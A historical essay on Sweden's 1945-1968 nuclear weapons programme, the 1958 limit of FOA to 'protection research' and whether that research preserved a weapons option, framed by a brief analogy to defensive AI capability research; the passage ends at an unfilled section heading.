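# Sweden's nuclear protection research and the question of defensive AI research as a hidden option

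## Sweden's nuclear plans before 1958

From 1945 until 1968 Sweden, a neutral country outside any military alliance, studied how to build an atomic bomb, but it never built one. Most of the research took place at the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (Försvarets forskningsanstalt, or FOA), a state laboratory, with help from AB Atomenergi, the largely state-owned company that ran the civilian nuclear programme. According to the historian Thomas Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, by 1968 Sweden had a nuclear programme that could have produced weapons within a few years. Yet since July 1958 parliament had restricted FOA to "protection research" (*skyddsforskning*), the study of nuclear weapons to defend against them, and had not permitted it to work directly towards a Swedish bomb.

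Parliament confined the laboratory to defence research in 1958, ten years before Sweden renounced nuclear weapons by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968. At the time, the government was still putting off the decision on whether to build the bomb and wanted to be able to say yes later, a policy called "freedom of action". Defensive AI research may be a parallel, since researchers study dangerous abilities of AI models, such as hacking, in order to guard against them.

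### What a plutonium bomb requires

An atomic bomb needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction of splitting atoms, in practice either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the rare form uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, and raising the share takes an enrichment plant, which only the great powers had in the 1940s and 1950s. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. FOA's physicists preferred plutonium from December 1945 onwards and kept to it in every later study. Their 1955 comparison, described in *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), a work for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, shows why. For three weapons a year, they put the plutonium route at 250 million kronor to build and 30 million a year to run. The cheaper of two enrichment methods cost slightly more to build and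 twice as much to run, and the other would have cost 1,200 million kronor to build.

To build a plutonium weapon, a country needs uranium and a reactor. Sweden had large quantities of uranium in shale, but at low concentration. A reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down so that the reaction keeps going. Sweden chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and is expensive to make. The next step is reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The fuel is so radioactive that the work must take place behind heavy shielding. In 1954, two FOA researchers drew up a plan that placed the plant in a huge rock cavern, with the process running along a trench about 150 metres long. A country also needs people who can design the weapon and a means of delivering it, for which the Swedish planners looked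 mainly to attack aircraft.

The hard part of building a Swedish bomb was getting plutonium, since the knowledge was comparatively easy to acquire. The United States had published a general account of its bomb project soon after Hiroshima, and in 1955 it released much more at a conference in Geneva under Atoms for Peace, its programme of nuclear assistance to friendly countries. A small team could also learn a lot from calculation and from experiments with ordinary explosives. By 1955 FOA had concluded that a Swedish weapon was technically possible if plutonium was available. In their 1954 briefing to the military command, FOA's planners assumed that making three to five weapons a year would take a reactor output of 170 megawatts. Sweden's only reactor, R1, which started in 1954 in a rock cavern under Stockholm, eventually reached one megawatt. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, and in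 November 1957 FOA had to ask the government for permission to acquire ten grams of the metal from abroad for research.

Getting weapons plutonium from a civilian programme posed further difficulties. Fuel left in a reactor for a long time builds up forms of plutonium that weapon designers do not want, so a reactor making weapons-grade plutonium must change its fuel often, whereas power station operators want to leave fuel in longer. AB Atomenergi studied the matter for FOA and in January 1958 recommended a separate reactor solely for weapons plutonium, on technical and economic grounds.

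The other difficulty was safeguards, the conditions and inspections that suppliers attach to nuclear goods. Under an agreement of January 1956, Sweden could buy American enriched uranium and heavy water for research, but it had to promise not to use them for weapons. Norway also sold heavy water, but there was no guarantee that it would supply enough. Making heavy water in Sweden would have cost about 50% more than importing it. Cheap imports helped the civilian programme, but Sweden could not use them for a bomb without breaking its promise.

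### FOA and AB Atomenergi

FOA opened on 1 April 1945, when the government merged three older bodies for military research. On 17 August, eleven days after Hiroshima, the representative of the Supreme Commander of the armed forces asked it for an account of the atomic bomb. Less than a year later, 27 FOA researchers and 27 outsiders were working on nuclear weapons questions. According to Jonter, FOA's main purpose was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the start it also looked into making the weapon. In December 1945 Torsten Magnusson, the head of the physics department, was already distinguishing protection research from design research, but the distinction was not binding for the next twelve and a half years.

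The same month, Gustaf Ljunggren, who headed the chemistry department, made the proposal that shaped the plans that followed. The Americans had built a weapons programme that produced civilian nuclear energy as a by-product. Ljunggren argued that Sweden should do the reverse, with energy as the main aim and plutonium as the by-product.

The state founded AB Atomenergi in 1947 and held four-sevenths of its shares. The rest belonged to 24 companies, most of them in energy, mining, steel and engineering. On 28 December 1949 the company signed an agreement with FOA, which the government approved in September 1950. FOA would do research of importance for defence, and AB Atomenergi would work on industrial uses. Each would share its results with the other, though FOA would do so only as far as military secrecy allowed, and each would take on paid assignments for the other. In a serious military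 situation the company would put its resources at FOA's disposal. In July 1950 most of FOA's nuclear physicists went to work for the company.

Jonter's *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, which draws on AB Atomenergi's archives, describes how the work was divided. FOA took charge of the device itself and of research into its effects. AB Atomenergi was to work out how to produce weapons-grade plutonium, look for heavy water that was not subject to foreign inspection, make the fuel and build a reprocessing plant. The company planned to do most of this work for civilian purposes whether or not Sweden wanted a bomb, because it hoped to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel and make better use of Swedish uranium. Only the grade of the plutonium would differ.

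Jonter thinks the military did not run the civilian programme from behind the scenes, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In 1953 FOA assigned its second major study of a Swedish bomb to Sigvard Eklund, head of research at the supposedly civilian company. Jonter finds the choice remarkable but explains it by how few Swedes understood reactors. Eklund had also worked at FOA earlier, including on its first study in 1948. The experts from the company and the government's Atomic Committee who reviewed his report insisted that uranium extraction should meet civilian as well as military needs, and worried about taking so many researchers away from the rest of society.

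In 1970 the industry minister, Krister Wickman, gave a roughly accurate account of how the energy programme related to the weapons option. He wrote that the programme's motives had been purely civilian, but also that freedom of action would have meant little unless Sweden could produce uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Both claims can be true, because a programme can have military value without a military motive. This made the Swedish option cheap to keep as long as civilian and military needs overlapped.

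### The debate of 1954 to 1957

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed Swedish nuclear weapons. The commander of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, had said publicly in 1952 that Sweden should acquire them, but serious debate began in 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, supported them in a published defence plan. He wanted them mainly for use against an invasion, and also as a deterrent. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) describes a political system with no settled view. By 1955 the Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were mildly sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had not taken a position.

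The governing Social Democrats were split over whether Sweden should build a nuclear bomb. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on the subject and discussed it with Niels Bohr. He at first favoured a Swedish bomb. The party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, opposed it, as did the whole pacifist wing.

The defensive argument was already useful to the government. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (Part 1)* (2009), a blog post that relies largely on a Swedish radio documentary, Erlander argued in a 1954 speech that a country must know how the weapon works to protect itself. His argument is true as far as it goes, but it sets no obvious limit on how much a country needs to know.

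The government held its first meeting on the question only in November 1955, ten years after FOA began work. In February 1956 Erlander asked the Social Democratic party board to postpone the decision because the government did not yet know enough about what production would require. He also argued that a Swedish decision to build would encourage other countries to do the same, making the disarmament negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union harder. Jonter points out that a delay would give opponents time to organise and press for disarmament, while supporters could continue the technical preparations. Erlander won a postponement until 1958, though Thorsson and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out of the meeting in protest.

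Postponing the decision did not calm the debate. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. A 1957 poll found 40 per cent of the public in favour of a Swedish bomb, 36 per cent against and 24 per cent unsure. Erlander began to have doubts the same year. Meanwhile, the military pressed ahead. In May 1957 the Supreme Commander ordered a new FOA study of a plutonium bomb and wanted a first result by August, to give politicians a basis for a decision.

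### Latent capability and hedging

How much did Sweden have by then? Specialists use the term latent capability for the ability to start a nuclear weapons programme if a government decides to. The American political scientist Stephen Meyer, whose scheme Jonter adopts, separated four steps on the way to a bomb:

1. A state decides to acquire latent capability.
2. It reaches latent capability.
3. It decides to manufacture weapons.
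4. It possesses them.

Meyer also counted an effort as a programme only if the state aimed to produce at least one device a year, on average, over several years, so a single improvised bomb would not qualify. A state has latent capability once it could carry out such a programme, even if it has no nuclear industry yet and would need up to six years to make its first weapon.

Meyer held that Sweden reached this point in 1957, a date taken from Jerome Garris, an American doctoral student who had worked only from open sources. Jonter, who had access to FOA's declassified papers, moves it to 1955. He bases this on FOA's study of November that year, in which Magnusson and colleagues from the universities and AB Atomenergi set out the steps of production and their approximate cost. By then Sweden also had a working reactor, a uranium project and trained people. On Jonter's reading, FOA expected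 a first weapon within six years if the country hurried, which is just within Meyer's limit.

That last point is weaker than it looks because six years is the shortest time in FOA's range. By Jonter's account, FOA expected production to take eight to ten years and thought a faster pace might save two. Jonter concedes that later research exposed technical problems and that the estimate may have been too optimistic. One could reply that a real decision in 1955 would have brought more money and people to those problems, and that Sweden already had more expertise than Meyer's beginner state. This is plausible but impossible to check. The earlier date seems right for what the Swedes knew. If so, a scholar relying on published material put the capability two years late, which is not surprising because most of that capability consisted of secret reports and trained scientists.

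*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a state is latent only if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. Sweden never built its planned reprocessing plant, so it would not count as latent in 1955 or 1957 unless laboratory work with tiny amounts of plutonium is enough.

None of these definitions requires a government to want the bomb. According to Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, participants at a 2014 workshop recognised that latency by itself reveals nothing about intentions. Hedging adds the intention, because the state deliberately keeps latent capability as insurance against a change in its circumstances. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* places hedging between pursuing nuclear weapons and abandoning a programme, and uses the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters feared in the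 1960s never appeared. The vocabulary is still unsettled. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026) keeps "latency" for capability that builds up unintentionally, whereas Meyer's scheme begins with a state deciding to acquire the capability. Meyer's broader sense suits Sweden better, because the Swedish capability was partly a by-product of energy policy and partly the result of military orders.

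By any of these accounts, freedom of action was a form of hedging, even if party management had as much to do with it as strategy. Postponing the decision let Erlander hold the Social Democrats together while leaving the research intact. By July 1958 FOA had prepared two plans, one in case Sweden chose to acquire nuclear weapons and one in case it chose not to. Parliament approved the second, but the government continued to insist that the decision was still open. FOA was now allowed to study nuclear weapons only to defend against them, which raised the question of whether that research could also preserve the option of acquiring them.

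## What protection research allowed, and where it became weapons design

### The two plans of July 1958

FOA's two plans are both dated 4 July 1958. The device programme covered the research FOA would need to design a Swedish weapon, and called for 395 people and about 120 million kronor between 1959 and 1965. The protection programme, for use if parliament said no to a weapon, called for 283 people and 100 million kronor, which was 72 per cent of the device programme's staff and 83 per cent of its budget.

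These sums covered only research. FOA estimated in 1955 that the plants for making plutonium weapons would cost more than twice as much as the whole device programme. Parliament's refusal saved about 20 million on research and much more on reactors and chemical plants that Sweden had not begun to build.

Protection research overlapped with weapons design partly because of its subject. According to Jonter, the protection programme was meant to learn about an attacker's nuclear weapons so that Sweden could organise its forces to withstand them. It was meant to inform strategic assessments, operational plans and tactics, and the design of tanks, fortifications and weapons that could counter a nuclear attack. An officer planning such a defence wants to know how powerful the enemy's warheads could be, which aircraft or guns could deliver them, and what they would do to a tank crew at a given distance.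 Answering these questions takes much of the physics that a weapon designer uses. The programme even included making plutonium, although it did not have to be weapons grade.

Similar size does not prove similar content, however. If FOA had made the protection programme just by cutting the design work from the device programme, it would have cut 112 people and 20 million kronor, or about 180,000 kronor per person, while the remaining staff would have cost about 350,000 each. It seems more likely that the protection programme also contained expensive work of its own, such as field trials, in which case the two plans had less in common than the totals suggest. But design work may have been that cheap, since much of it was calculation. Either way, FOA would still have a nuclear research staff of nearly 300 if parliament said no.

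Much of FOA's nuclear research was plainly defensive. Its researchers studied how shock waves affect living organisms and how to clean up radioactive dust. The Royal Agricultural College and the Royal Veterinary College helped them study radiation in the environment, and companies built measuring instruments for them. In 1959 FOA set up a trial department to work only on protection against nuclear weapons, and parliament made it permanent in July 1961. The dispute over FOA is about the rest of its nuclear work, and depends on what the government and parliament had forbidden.

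### How the rule changed

In the 1958 defence bill, the government ruled out "research aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons" unless parliament decided on it. Jonter finds no other clarification of the outer limit in the bill, so the limit depended on the word "directly", which left room for research that would help a weapons designer without having that as its purpose.

Thorsson and more than thirty other members of the lower house had tried to close this gap before the vote, in a motion of April 1958 (Thorsson 1958, *Motioner i Andra kammaren, nr 546*). They accepted the postponement on condition that it applied in every respect. They had no objection to research on the effects of nuclear weapons and on protection against them, but they opposed any research aimed directly or indirectly at weapon construction, and any preparations for such research. They also opposed buying missiles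 that could carry both conventional and nuclear warheads, arguing that such missiles were so expensive that people would later demand the most destructive warhead available. The bill parliament approved in July kept the word "directly".

The government had to apply the rule in the next budget. The Supreme Commander wanted FOA to seek money for research that would, as soon as possible, supply the basis for designing nuclear devices. Meanwhile, the research would give politicians an increasingly firm technical and economic basis for a later decision. FOA estimated that it would need 2.8 million kronor for 1959/60 and about 6 million a year after that. The defence minister refused, and Statsutskottet (1959), parliament's appropriations committee, backed the refusal on 8 May 1959.

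FOA's general research grant still rose in the same budget, from 17 million to 23.6 million kronor. FOA had asked for a rise of 9.84 million, or 7.04 million without the design money, and got 6.6 million. Not all of the rise went to nuclear work, because the grant also covered missiles and electronics. The design money, which fell outside protection research, was about a tenth of the total grant FOA had requested in 1959. The estimates were rough, and FOA admitted that it could not calculate the need exactly. If it had received the refused sums every year up to 1964/65, they would have come to about 33 million kronor, well above the 20 million that separated the two plans of 1958.

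The members of Statsutskottet all claimed to be defending freedom of action, but they disagreed about what it required. The majority thought that funding design research would to some extent bind the state's later decision on the weapon itself. They added that Sweden could wait without delaying a possible bomb by much, and that waiting would emphasize the weight it gave to international talks on ending nuclear tests. Four members, including the Conservative leader Jarl Hjalmarson, argued that freedom of action would be real only if the research started in time. They also wanted uranium and heavy water production to proceed without delay. Another ten members called the research a preparedness measure that committed nobody to a bomb, but they wanted the parties to negotiate before parliament voted any money.

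Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different things. The minority was concerned with the technical choices that would still be open in a few years, while the majority was concerned with the political momentum that builds once a laboratory has a budget for designing a weapon. The majority's position depended on the claim that waiting would do little harm, which was plausible in 1959. As the ten members pointed out, the timetable also depended on uranium, heavy water, reactors and separation plants, and these depended on the civilian energy programme.

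In December 1959 a committee of the Social Democratic party recommended broader protection research. Erlander chaired it and had appointed both supporters and opponents of a Swedish bomb. The members thought it impossible to separate protection clearly from design, so they proposed that the government issue guidelines and settle doubtful cases itself. This left the decision to a government that had its own reasons for keeping the distinction unclear. The committee did keep one limit, which Jonter describes as a ban on research with the direct goal of enabling the manufacture of nuclear weapons.

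The committee also argued that protection research could never supply enough information to design a weapon. That would take more exact calculations, laboratory experiments and tests with weapons-grade material, and Sweden would not be ready for those for several years. Parliament therefore did not need to decide on design research before 1963 at the earliest, and the government would keep full freedom of action until then. On this argument, broader protection research was safe, and a ban on design research would not delay a bomb, because Sweden could not yet begin the decisive work. Once the civilian programme could supply the materials, however, a ban would start to cause delay.

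FOA had meanwhile asked for 5.6 million kronor for 1960/61 to produce basic information for designing a nuclear device, twice the sum it had failed to get a year earlier. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused again, citing the government's 1958 position. But he also called the existing research too narrow and promised a proposal to extend it.

The government's directive to FOA for 1960/61 followed in the spring, with a covering letter dated 17 June 1960. FOA was to study anything important for understanding the effects of different nuclear weapons and the conditions for using them in combat, and to develop methods and equipment for military and civilian protection. The head of the Department of Defence was to approve its research programme. The government also forbade FOA to do any research meant to supply "basic technical and economic information" that Sweden could use to make or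 test nuclear weapons.

This was broader than the 1958 rule, because FOA could count almost any question about how a weapon behaves as a question about the conditions for its use in combat. It was also stricter, because the ban now covered information as well as design, and economic as well as technical information. Read literally, the ban ruled out the kind of feasibility study that FOA had been writing for the Supreme Commander since 1948.

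The ban lasted two years. The government repeated it in similar guidelines to FOA for 1961/62 but dropped it from 1962/63, and nobody has established why. Olof Forssberg, the senior Defence Department lawyer who led a government inquiry in 1987, thought the ban was hard to reconcile with freedom of action, which parliament had accepted and the defence minister had promised to observe. He also thought the directive had been stricter than parliament's 1958 decision. He found that the research programmes barely changed after the ban ended.

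Jonter doubts that the 1958 decision was so permissive. If it had been, the Social Democratic committee would have had no reason to press for broader research, nor Andersson to promise it. He suspects that the government found the ban too restrictive but did not want to ask parliament for a wider mandate while opposition to the bomb was growing, so it stopped stating the limit. In February 1962 a group working for the Supreme Commander asked for the restrictions on research to be lifted step by step, and by July the ban had gone. The timing gives Jonter's view some support but does not prove that one led to the other.

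The government still enforced a limit, though it had stopped putting it in writing. Parliament had said in 1958 that design research needed its approval, which it had not given. When FOA drew up a plan to meet the Supreme Commander's wish for a shorter production time, the government rejected the plan in the 1966 budget. FOA had asked for 6 million kronor and received 3 million, to be spent on other things such as long-term defence planning.

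### Four ways of drawing the line

Each version of the rule implies a test of whether work counts as protection research. Under the 1958 bill, the test is the work's aim. The protection programme adds a test of the material used, since its plutonium did not have to be weapons grade. Under the 1960 directive, the test is what information the work produces. The directive bound FOA but not the Supreme Commander, who had been entitled to give it assignments since FOA was founded. That gap adds a fourth test, based on who commissioned the work. The table applies the four tests to five pieces of work.

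| Work | Aim | Material | Information produced | Who commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast trials at Nausta and elsewhere, from 1956 | Protection | Conventional explosives | Effects of blast | Before the rule existed |
| FOA's 1959 request to AB Atomenergi and the plutonium studies of 1960 | Manufacture, at least in the costings | None, only paper | What the 1960 ban covered | FOA, perhaps on behalf of the Supreme Commander |
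| Data for SAAB's missile study, around 1960 | A Swedish weapon | None, only paper | Technical, about the missile's load | The army administration |
| Studies of Swedish nuclear weapons, 1961 and 1962 | Preparing manufacture | None, only paper | What the 1960 ban covered | The Supreme Commander |
| Plutonium metal by the gram, from 1962/63 | Open to dispute | Below weapons grade, according to Forssberg | No written ban by then | FOA, in its own programme |

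The blast trials were clearly protection research, because they let researchers measure the blast effects of a nuclear weapon without using nuclear material or learning how to make a bomb. From 1956 Swedish researchers set off conventional explosives at Nausta in the north of the country, and later also at a firing range in Uppland. According to Jonter, the shock wave from the largest charge, 36 tons, was as strong at a given distance as that of a 20-kiloton nuclear weapon at eight times that distance. This follows from a standard scaling rule, by which the distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the energy released. Eight times the distance therefore requires 512 times the energy, and 512 times 36 tons is a little over 18,000 tons, or roughly 20 kilotons.

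Using conventional explosives did not by itself make work protection research rather than weapons design. In the mid-1960s FOA's protection research also included making and testing conventional charges and developing ways to manufacture them. FOA said it did this to describe and analyse different types of nuclear weapon so that it could judge what an enemy might do. Only this stated purpose separated the work from weapons design.

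The argument over whether FOA broke the rule is mainly about its request to AB Atomenergi. In September 1959 FOA asked the company to investigate the technical and economic conditions for producing weapons-grade plutonium, using Swedish uranium and heavy water free from foreign inspection. The company proposed an approach in November, and FOA agreed six days later. During the spring and summer of 1960 the company delivered detailed reports on reactors and on a Swedish plutonium factory, with precise cost and staffing figures and a location for the plant.

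Jonter defends the technical half of the request because a country that wants to protect itself needs to know the properties of nuclear weapons, and FOA was collecting information about weapons-grade plutonium, not using any. He is much more doubtful about the economic half, because he cannot see why protection should require knowing the cost of each stage of Swedish production. The conditions FOA attached to the materials strengthen his doubt. An enemy's bomb does not depend on Swedish uranium, and only a country that wants to keep a weapons option has much reason to insist on heavy water that no supplier can inspect.

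Jonter also claims that these studies broke the 1960 directive, but the dates complicate this. One of the company's reports is dated 28 April 1960, before the directive. The directive applied to the fiscal year that began in July, and Jonter gives two dates for the factory study, 20 June and 23 August. Some of the work was therefore finished before the strictest version of the rule took effect, and FOA had ordered all of it under the looser 1958 wording.

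The budget decision of May 1959 is better evidence against FOA. The government, supported by Statsutskottet, had refused to pay for research meant to give politicians a firmer technical and economic basis for a decision on nuclear weapons. Four months later FOA ordered a study of the technical and economic conditions for making weapons-grade plutonium. The refused money was for research on the device, while the study was about its material, but the purpose was close enough that FOA could hardly have thought the government and the committee would welcome the study as protection research.

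The material test misses all of this, since FOA needed no plutonium to order a report. It is less clear who commissioned the work. FOA might have been acting only as a go-between for the Supreme Commander, who needed such figures for his own planning. Jonter finds this reading strained, because FOA wrote to the company itself.

Only the aim test gives a clear answer about FOA's work with SAAB, the Swedish aircraft maker. The army administration had asked SAAB to study a ground-based missile that could carry nuclear warheads. FOA had already given SAAB the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton device, and now agreed to help with data for the missile. The head of the army also asked for the smallest possible diameter of a nuclear artillery shell, and FOA answered. That question could have been defensive, since an army has good reason to ask whether enemy guns can fire nuclear shells. But SAAB was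 studying a missile for Sweden. FOA used no plutonium, the data contained little about how to manufacture a weapon, and the order came from the army. The missile work was the kind of preparation that Thorsson and her colleagues had wanted to rule out in 1958, when they objected to missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

The Supreme Commander's studies went furthest. In May 1961 a working party finished a draft called *Svenska kärnstridsmedel* ("Swedish nuclear armaments"). The draft's starting point was that Sweden should keep its freedom of action within protection research while preparing for production, and should be able to wind down these preparations smoothly if circumstances changed. The working party compared the reactors that might supply the plutonium and concluded that Sweden already knew enough to build a first, crude device if it had the material.

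The Supreme Commander's planners then wanted a more thorough study, and a "nuclear device group" reported in February 1962. FOA was closely involved in the study but did not run it. The group assessed the military value of the weapons, the aircraft and submarines that could carry them and the choice of reactor, and compared the cost of a programme of 100 devices with the defence budget. It wanted Sweden to put off the final decision while doing everything needed to acquire the weapons quickly. It thought Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if the great powers agreed to ban nuclear weapons, and arm itself if they did not.

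This work was not protection research, either in its aim or in the information it produced. It was allowed only because the Supreme Commander had ordered it and the directive did not apply to him. Jonter asks what the rule was for if FOA could do for the Supreme Commander what it could not do for itself. He also considers a subtler defence, that the government had forbidden *research* aimed at producing information for manufacture but had not forbidden FOA to *supply* such information. FOA's scientists could then do protection research until the Supreme Commander asked a question, and answer it as his advisers from what they already knew. Jonter thinks this distinction, if anyone relied on it, only makes the rule look more like a political manoeuvre.

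But the rule did restrict some work. In 1962 the nuclear device group complained that it urgently needed to be allowed to study "pure design details that can only be partially studied under the protection research programme". The group had an interest in wider permission, so it may have exaggerated, but it would have had little reason to complain if FOA was already doing whatever it liked. The complaint suggests that the rule restricted work on the inner details of the device much more than planning for reactors, costs and aircraft.

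The work on plutonium metal is harder to classify. FOA finished a plutonium laboratory at Ursvik, near Stockholm, in 1958/59, with sealed boxes for handling the toxic material and a furnace for casting small amounts of metal. In 1962/63 it began producing the metal at a one-gram scale. Between 1960 and 1967 it had about 600 grams of plutonium available. Forssberg found that it never used more than half a kilogram and that none of it was weapons grade by FOA's own criteria. The work therefore easily passes the material test.

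In his study of AB Atomenergi, Jonter explains that FOA worked on plutonium metal because a weapon needs plutonium in that form. FOA had listed making plutonium metal in the device programme, which parliament turned down in 1958. FOA's laboratory therefore did work from the rejected programme under the approved protection programme. A defender of FOA could reply that the protection programme also allowed plutonium production, and that understanding an enemy's weapon requires some knowledge of the metal in it.

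Even the material test is uncertain. Jonter first reports that under the protection programme the plutonium "need not" be weapons grade, and later that it "must not" be. If the first is right, the programme did not require weapons-grade plutonium but did not prohibit it either.

Of these five pieces of work, only the blast trials pass every test. The material test is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can weigh plutonium and measure its grade, but it allows all theoretical studies, which made up much of Sweden's progress by the early 1960s. The aim test requires knowledge of motives, and FOA had two. Parliament had confined it to protection, while the Supreme Commander wanted it to prepare for a possible decision to build nuclear weapons. Jonter calls this an inherent contradiction that could not last unless the government broadened the meaning of protection research.

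The information test comes closest to what a critic would want. It rules out costings, sites and production plans, which help little with defence and a great deal with building a bomb. But freedom of action would have meant little to a government that had no idea what a bomb would cost or how long one would take to build. That conflict may explain why the information test lasted only two years.

### Did FOA break the rule?

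The journalist Christer Larsson gave the harshest answer in *History of the Swedish Atom Bomb* (1985). He spent a year on the story for the technical magazine *Ny Teknik*, held hundreds of interviews and challenged the secrecy of documents at FOA and the Defence Staff. The magazine said that a handful of technicians, officers and politicians around Erlander knew this history but the Swedish people and parliament did not, and that it showed "how democratic principles can be eliminated". In Jonter's summary, Larsson held that this inner circle had pushed through plutonium production, design research and the manufacture of weapon components against the guidelines that parliament had set for FOA. The Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report* described the charge as one of violating a moratorium imposed by parliament.

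There was no moratorium as broad as that. In 1958 parliament ruled out research aimed directly at weapons design and accepted everything short of that, including some work that would be useful to a designer. If it had adopted Thorsson's proposed wording, "neither directly nor indirectly", the AB Atomenergi studies alone would have given Larsson a strong case. It is fair to ask whether members of parliament understood how much the word "directly" allowed, but that is a separate question from whether FOA broke the rule.

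Forssberg, who had full access to FOA's archive, rejected Larsson's account on almost every point. He argued that parliament had allowed any research needed to understand the effects of nuclear weapons, even if it also produced some information useful for designing them. He concluded that FOA had followed the government's regulations throughout, and that the government had been well informed and had kept parliament informed.

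This is a convincing reading of the 1958 bill. It is much weaker on the 1960 directive, with its explicit ban on technical and economic information, because Forssberg did not discuss in detail how to interpret the wording. Jonter points out that Forssberg simply states that FOA stayed within the limits. Forssberg also made an admission that matters more than this verdict. He wrote that the main motive for FOA's research was the knowledge needed for tactics and protection, but that an important secondary motive until 1968 was to preserve Sweden's freedom to make its own nuclear weapons.

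Jonter (2001) sides with Forssberg against Larsson on what parliament had decided, and finds that FOA generally kept within the limits. But he concludes that it overstepped them a few times between 1958 and 1962, and his main example is the plutonium studies of 1960. More broadly, he charges that the government introduced the term "protection research" to escape criticism while design work continued so that it could produce technical and economic estimates. At one point he wonders whether the whole of protection research was "just playing to the gallery".

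These two judgements, one about whether FOA obeyed the rule and the other about why the government made it, are compatible. A government that has to hold a divided party together has good reason to write a rule that sounds strict but allows most of the useful work, and a laboratory can follow such a rule most of the time without much trouble.

In his 2019 article, Jonter wrote more bluntly that the concept of protection research had served in practice "as a cover for continuing technical preparations", so that Sweden could move quickly to weapons design if its policy changed. He again cited FOA's studies of weapons design and its calculations of production costs, but he no longer spoke of a few exceptions.

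The word "cover" describes the costings and the missile data well, but it is too strong for the programme as a whole. Much of FOA's protection research really was about protection, and the government turned down FOA's requests for design money in 1959, 1960 and 1966. If protection research had been merely a cover, FOA would not have needed to keep asking. The government may have wanted to be seen refusing, but the refusals did deny FOA the money.

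The FOA physicist Anders Fröman disagreed with Jonter from the other side. Fröman had helped to declassify the documents on which the 2001 study relies, and he corrected technical misunderstandings in a draft. Jonter thanks him in the acknowledgements and notes that Fröman did not accept all the conclusions, especially those about protection research, but does not give Fröman's reasons. Fröman was defending his own institute, but he also knew better than a historian which calculations a defender needs. His dissent therefore deserves some weight on the physics of the device, but less on what a Swedish plutonium factory would cost, since no expertise in physics is needed to see whom such a figure would help.

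In January 1963 another FOA scientist, the chemist Jan Rydberg, who had drawn up the early plans for separating plutonium, spoke to Glenn Seaborg, the head of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg asked whether Sweden was planning to make nuclear weapons. According to the record of the conversation that Jonter cites, Rydberg replied that there was no such programme, but that protection research was producing knowledge that would be of practical value if Sweden decided to acquire nuclear weapons. Seaborg said he understood this, and that the United States took an extremely negative view of it.

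## How far Sweden was from a bomb

The knowledge that Rydberg described to Seaborg was useful to the government only if it brought a Swedish bomb nearer. Supporters of the 1958 bill argued that Sweden could watch the international situation for some years, do protection research in the meantime, and still lose little time if the outlook worsened. Freedom of action therefore depended on lead time, the time from a decision to build until the first usable weapon. The lead time had to be short enough for Sweden to have a weapon before the danger arrived, and it had to stay short while the government waited.

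Nobody seems to have settled how short the lead time to a bomb had to be. In March 1965 the staff preparing a meeting of the military chiefs complained that "freedom of action" was too vague for rational planning. It is easier to check whether the lead time stayed short, because FOA and the military kept estimating it.

### The estimates

The table sets their estimates, which Jonter found in the archives, beside two that writers made long afterwards.

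| Estimate | Result | Counted from | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA, 1955 | 8 to 10 years, about 6 if hurried | Start of the programme | First weapon from plants built to make three or five a year |
| FOA's device programme, July 1958 | 1966 | A yes in July 1959 | One prototype |
| Nuclear device group, February 1962 | 1972 | No fixed date, with gradual preparation | First of a planned hundred weapons |
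| Military planners, 1963 | 7 years | A yes | Start of production in a programme of a hundred |
| Military planners, 1965 | 5.5 years | A yes | Start of production in a programme of a hundred |
| Larsson, writing in 1985 about 1965 | 6 months | A yes from parliament | First weapon |
| Jonter, writing in 2001 about the mid-1960s | At most 2 years | A yes | First weapon of a series |

Even after building a prototype or a first production weapon, Sweden would have needed years to make the hundred weapons that the military wanted. In 1955 FOA assumed that each weapon would need 6 kilograms of plutonium, so a hundred would need 600. The separate military reactor that AB Atomenergi sketched in January 1958 would have made 40 kilograms a year, enough for a hundred weapons after fifteen years. In 1962 the engineering company ASEA thought that Marviken, a power reactor planned near Norrköping, could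 make 125 kilograms a year, which would have cut the time to about five years. The nuclear device group estimated the cost of a hundred weapons over both ten and fifteen years.

The estimated time to a Swedish bomb grew between 1958 and 1962. In 1958 FOA expected a prototype seven years after a decision to build one. In 1962 the nuclear device group expected its first weapon in ten years. The group had chosen a slow route because it wanted to postpone the decision and make the plutonium in civilian reactors, and it said a pure weapons programme would be much quicker. But it also blamed delays in the civilian programme for moving the date from 1966 to 1972. It thought Sweden could limit the delay to two or three years by ordering heavy water free of safeguards almost at once. So Sweden was losing time by waiting, for reasons that had little to do with how much FOA knew about weapons.

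By 1965 the estimate had fallen to five and a half years. That was two and a half to four and a half years shorter than the 1955 estimate for work at a normal pace, and six months shorter than the one for work at a hurried pace.

The planners attributed the fall from seven years to five and a half mainly to the faster growth of nuclear knowledge. If they were right, research did a good deal to preserve the option. But the 1965 calculation also replaced the planned reactor for both civilian and military needs with one designed only to make plutonium. The nuclear device group had already said that a pure weapons programme would save a lot of time, so the change of reactor could explain much of the reduction. Jonter's account does not separate the two effects.

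### Six months or two years?

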